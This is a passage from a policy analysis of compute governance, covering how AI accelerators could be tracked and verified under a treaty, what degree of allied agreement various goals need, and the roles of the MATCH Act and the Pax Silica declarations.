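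These methods avoid much of the trust problem. A Chinese inspector in Virginia could bring his own camera and power meter, which are far simpler than a GPU and easier for the Americans to check for hidden functions. External methods might also work on chips sold before any mandate, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether they could cover every case. Even a guarantee processor could come from a less advanced factory than the one that makes the accelerator, because it can run much more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could develop one in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year.

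Inspectors can inspect only the data centres they know about, though satellites can help find the largest. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts needs cooling towers or big chillers that look odd on a building of its size. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. One small study is weak evidence for a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But there are convincing physical reasons why small data centres are harder to spot. At one megawatt, a data centre's chillers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

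The 30,000 missing chips would be easy to see in a single 30-megawatt building, unless someone had disguised it. If they were spread across 30 sites of 1,000 chips each, satellites would probably miss them. Electricity records might not reveal them either, because plenty of ordinary businesses draw a megawatt around the clock, and a government that was hiding chips would be unlikely to hand over honest records from its own power companies. Scattered chips are harder to use together, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. It is still uncertain whether that approach can keep up with the frontier.

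*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. It adds that physical inspection, like on-chip mechanisms, depends on a secure supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if the parties track every new chip, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. Otherwise, new chips can keep reaching hidden sites, and the parties have to keep searching.

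That first search would be hard. Epoch AI could name the owners of only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in its count. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, more than 30 times as many as in the illustration. Allied packaging records and a new mandate would not be enough to find them all. Investigators would have to rely mostly on declarations, old sales records, whistleblowers and spies, and a treaty might have to allow some uncertainty about the oldest chips while requiring a strict count of the new ones.

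Inspectors could therefore replace common on-chip rules for many purposes, but they would still need access to the plants that make new chips. Congress could grant some of the access they need on its own. In 1998 it passed a law that lets international inspectors into American chemical plants to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it could do the same for data centres and for the packaging plants that TSMC plans in Arizona.

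Taiwan would be the hardest case, because it would have to admit inspectors who reported, directly or indirectly, to Beijing. Its nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency's inspectors check its nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. American backing helped make that agreement possible, but Taiwan had to sign it too.

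## Which goals need allied agreement, and when?

Washington could start looking for smuggled chips with a US law alone, though the law would work better if the countries that chips pass through helped with investigations. Washington would later need the cooperation of chipmaking countries if accelerators from new foreign designers became common or if a treaty required inspections of their factories. Several arrangements fall between a US law and full harmonization, and some require little from allies.

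### Five levels of agreement

1. **US mandate alone.** Congress requires a mechanism in covered chips, and the Commerce Department writes the rules and judges the results. Allied governments do nothing new.
2. **Shared information and enforcement.** Governments exchange shipping records, factory records and suspicious location results, and their police act on one another's leads. Nobody changes what goes into a chip.
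3. **Production rule.** Allied foundries, memory makers and packagers serve designs above a set performance only if those designs carry the mechanism.
4. **Common technical requirements.** Producer states write the same or compatible requirements into their own laws and enforce them on the designers in their territory.
5. **Joint control.** Several governments, or an international body, run the system together. They share the keys, the servers and the raw records, so no country can falsify the results by itself.

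A production rule and common technical requirements are both forms of harmonization, but a production rule requires much less of an ally. South Korea could make its factories check for a mechanism that American engineers had specified, without taking a position on how a chip should prove its location. Governments could also skip levels, for example by jointly counting the chips that leave a plant without agreeing on any feature of the chips.

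### How a production rule would work

If a start-up in Paris designed an accelerator as fast as an H100, a US mandate on American designers wouldn't cover it. Under a production rule, the start-up would need a certificate from a regulator or an approved laboratory that its design includes the mechanism. TSMC would ask for the certificate before printing wafers, SK Hynix before shipping memory, and the packager before joining the two. At the final test, the packager would hold back any chip without a valid identity key.

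A refusal by any one of these companies would stop the chip from being made, so the rule could work even if some producer countries didn't join. Memory is the best place to start, because the only big suppliers of high-bandwidth memory outside China are two South Korean companies and Micron. An agreement between Washington and Seoul could therefore cover nearly every accelerator outside China that uses this memory, including FuriosaAI's and Rebellions' chips. Taiwan could block FuriosaAI's chip at TSMC but not Rebellions', which Samsung fabricates and packages in-house.

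The memory route would miss accelerators that don't use high-bandwidth memory, including some inference chips. A packager could also order extra stacks for a certified design and put them in a different design, so the memory makers would need to compare their shipments with the number of finished chips.

The Commerce Department has already made foreign foundries check their customers' designs. In January 2025 it told foundries to presume that a chip made on an advanced process was a restricted accelerator unless an approved designer or packager vouched for it. A production rule would add a security check to the performance checks that foundries already make.

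A foundry can only check for features that are in the chip. The Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits at the customer's site, and a foundry can't check in advance that those audits will happen. Until Commerce requires a hardware feature, a production rule could require little more than a sound identity key.

Which chips a rule covers also depends on its performance threshold. FuriosaAI's card scores about 4,100 on the measure that US export law uses, just below the main limit of 4,800, although a chip below that limit can still be controlled if its performance is high enough for its area. Rebellions' chip scores about 16,000. No threshold would help with accelerators that Huawei makes at SMIC with its own memory, because no allied factory would be involved.

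### The least that would do

| Goal | Least arrangement that would do | Why less would fall short | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smuggling now | US mandate with shared enforcement, mainly by transit countries such as Malaysia and Singapore | The mandate raises alarms, but only local police can search a site against the owner's wishes | Start with the mandate and add foreign help as cases arise |
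| Keeping coverage over time | Production rule, beginning with South Korean memory | Shared enforcement does nothing about chips that have no mechanism | Before allied designers sell in large numbers |
| Treaty verification | Joint control of the count of new chips | China would not trust records that only Washington and its allies had seen | Before a treaty takes effect |

A mandate without any foreign help would still help somewhat against smugglers, but catching front companies requires local police. Other governments can provide that help without a formal agreement, as Singapore did when it charged three people and Malaysia did when it introduced its permit rule. Producer countries would contribute less than transit countries, mainly by prosecuting anyone who stole chips or keys from a factory.

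The case for a production rule depends on how fast allied designers grow. If they supplied 0.1 per cent of new computing power in 2026 and tripled their share every year, they would supply 0.3 per cent in 2027 and 8.1 per cent in 2030. If governments needed a year to agree and designers needed two more to change their chips, talks would have to start at the beginning of 2027 for the rule to be ready by 2030.

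That growth would be extraordinary, however. The world's computing power is growing about 2.6-fold a year, so designers who tripled their share in a year would have to increase output nearly eightfold. FuriosaAI plans to roughly double its output in 2027, which would reduce its share. Governments could reasonably wait until allied designers' output was growing faster than the market, but waiting until those designers had a large share would make them about three years late.

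Treaty verification requires the most allied involvement, though inspectors could count chips at packaging plants without common technical requirements. If the treaty relied on chips to report how their owners used them, the parties would need common technical requirements and shared control of the keys and servers. The two less demanding goals would not require allied states to write identical chip security laws.

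### Acting first or agreeing first

Speed is the best reason for the United States to act alone first. If Washington delayed the final chip security rule from December 2027 to the end of 2028 to get allied agreement, and growth continued at 2.6-fold a year, the world would add about 216 million H100-equivalents in the extra year. If a fifth of them went abroad, about 43 million would reach foreign data centres without a security mechanism.

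A single regulator can also correct its mistakes faster than a group of governments can. If pings from Malaysian data centres turned out to be too slow, Commerce could revise the rule without reopening negotiations in four capitals. CEPA's *Export Controls* notes that the European Union takes about a year just to update its control list. A working American system would also let allies examine its results. South Korean officials are more likely to accept location checks if they can see how often the checks raise false alarms.

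Negotiations tend to settle on whatever the most reluctant government will accept, which supporters of acting alone might cite in their favor. But rules can also be weakened without allied negotiations, as when Congress weakened the reporting duty in its own bill.

The case for agreeing early rests on how long chips take to design. A leading accelerator commonly takes two to four years from first specification to volume sale, and designers settle its security circuits early. Changing them late requires new masks, the stencils that print the circuit, and months of repeated testing. The masks alone cost tens of millions of dollars for a leading chip. If Washington chose one kind of security circuit and its allies later chose another, designers might have to pay for both.

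There is less reason to wait for allied agreement when the mechanism is mostly software, because Nvidia can change a location check after selling the chip. Waiting matters more for the stronger mechanisms that Commerce could require after its first assessment, in about December 2028. Allies that want a say in the hardware should therefore take part in that assessment.

Rapid growth in the world's computing power also makes early mistakes less serious, because older chips soon become a small part of the total. An agreement signed in 2027 could do more lasting harm if it committed several governments to a design that turned out to be easy to defeat.

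As a low-effort exception, governments could agree now on the format of the certificate that identifies each chip and on how a landmark server reads it. A server in Seoul could then check chips from any designer, and each country could still choose its own mechanism.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries act separately, they leave gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen. The argument concerns several layers of AI controls together, and it applies better to chips that change hands after sale than to building security mechanisms into chips. A smuggler can use a gap between Malaysian and Singaporean law to hide a server, but a gap between American and Dutch law on chip security makes almost no difference today because Dutch companies design hardly any accelerators.

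### What happened with chipmaking tools

The United States acted before its allies once, when it restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China. The Commerce Department announced those controls and its first controls on advanced AI chips on the same day. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the package the most expansive export control action in decades.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
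| Late January 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan agree to join the controls on tools |
| March 2023 | Both governments announce their plans |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rules take effect |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect |

The United States could act without its allies on AI chips. More than 95 per cent of the AI chips China used were American designs, according to Allen's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*. No Dutch or Japanese company could replace Nvidia.

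Chipmaking tools were different because allied companies made many of the best ones. ASML had no American rival in advanced lithography, and Tokyo Electron competed directly with American makers of etching machines. According to 6do.world's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the United States could reshape China's chip industry by itself in the short term, but the policy could have backfired badly later if Dutch and Japanese companies had filled the gaps. The Netherlands and Japan reached a deal with the United States less than four months after the American rules, so acting first did not stop these allies from joining and may have hurried them.

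But the allied rules took months to come into force, and China used the time to buy more tools. Its tool imports in June and July 2023 were about 70 per cent higher than a year earlier, and its share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was also filling older orders that it had been too busy to meet, so not all of this was a rush to beat the rules.

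An agreement before October 2022 would have closed the American, Dutch and Japanese routes at the same time. It would also have taken months of talks, and if news of them had leaked, Chinese companies could have stockpiled from all three countries at once. The damaging delay came between the public announcement and enforcement. Congress is about to create a similar delay by giving Commerce a year to write the chip security rule. At the recent growth rate, foreign buyers will receive roughly 17 million H100-equivalents without a security mechanism during 2027. Traders who expect location checks to obstruct their business have good reason to buy that year, and an allied agreement would not shorten the delay.

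Allied agreement on chipmaking tools left problems unresolved too. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that compliance differed between American and allied companies. Park recalls that Japan also worried about provoking China and harming Japanese companies with many Chinese customers. Chip security should cost allies less. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. By contrast, a chip security rule would require TSMC to make a few more checks, but TSMC would not lose any large group of customers.

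### The Match Act

Congress wants to avoid another long wait for allied rules on tools. The Match Act's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Representatives introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's method has three stages:

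1. US officials have 150 days from enactment to persuade allies to match American controls. The controls cover all the facilities of five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.
2. If talks are going well, the administration can take another 90 days. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* explains that four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) must jointly certify the progress.
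3. If an ally still falls short, Commerce applies the foreign direct product rule to its companies' tools.

If the president signs the bill in late December, the 150 days will end in late May 2027 and the extension in late August. Sources differ on what allies must do by then. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a deadline for harmonizing their controls, but according to the release from Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who sponsors the Senate version, they must demonstrate progress. This difference could decide whether the method works. In 2023 Japan took about 175 days to get from the January agreement to enforcement, and the Netherlands took about 215, so both would have missed a strict 150-day deadline even though they had already agreed.

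The threat is credible because foreign toolmakers rely on American technology. ChinaTalk notes that a company that ignored the rule could in theory face fines, asset seizures and the loss of that technology. CNAS (2026) also sees the deadline as a way to solve a coordination problem, since no country wants to be first to give up the Chinese market. If the threat makes the Netherlands and Japan move together, neither loses sales to the other.

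The threat could also damage cooperation. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* reports that the Dutch government joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains, during a row over export controls on ASML. The negotiators have since softened the bill. Eastland reports that it would let ASML and others service restricted machines with US permission, while an earlier draft banned servicing outright. The Korea Times reports that by 11 November the Trump administration had given technical feedback on the bill but had not endorsed it.

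Washington could get a production rule for chips the same way, by asking Seoul and Taipei to adopt one and threatening to impose it on their factories if they refused. The leverage would be just as strong, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American tools. But making the threat now would be a poor use of that leverage, because allied designers sell so few accelerators and Washington may need those governments' help with smuggling cases. An imposed rule would also lack Korean inspectors. The threat makes more sense later, if allied chips without security mechanisms become common and talks fail.

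### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the obvious forum for an agreement among producer states. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with a declaration on securing supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and software. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the first signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Others joined in 2026, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India.

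The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, formally signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 24 June 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). Earlier sources disagree about whether the Netherlands had already joined. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* counted it among the December 2025 signatories, and van Gerven (2025), in *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains*, reported five days later that it had joined. But Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left it out of the seven signatories, and CEPA's *Pax Silica* described it in January 2026 as only a guest.

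The declaration does not require security mechanisms in chips. Its closest passage supports cooperation on enforcing each country's policies to protect sensitive technologies, which could include tracking down smuggled accelerators. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

A second text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, goes slightly further. Ten countries signed it: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which lists theft and "illicit transfer" among the dangers to sensitive technologies and describes protecting those technologies as a shared endeavour. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi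 meeting* (2026) describes this as a promise to work together against smuggling, but the text is vaguer. It sets no duties, deadlines or penalties, and it does not mention chip security mechanisms either.

The signatories also plan working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security and resilience. According to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, they will draw up a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection. A working group could arrange for members to share records of accelerator shipments without negotiating a new treaty. Those records would be useful against smugglers because Singapore is a member. The group would also be a sensible place to discuss a production rule for memory, since South Korea belongs to it.

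Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest but has signed neither declaration, and Malaysia is not a member. Washington would have to negotiate separately with Taiwan, whose factories package most accelerators, and with Malaysia, whose police are best placed to search a server room in Johor.
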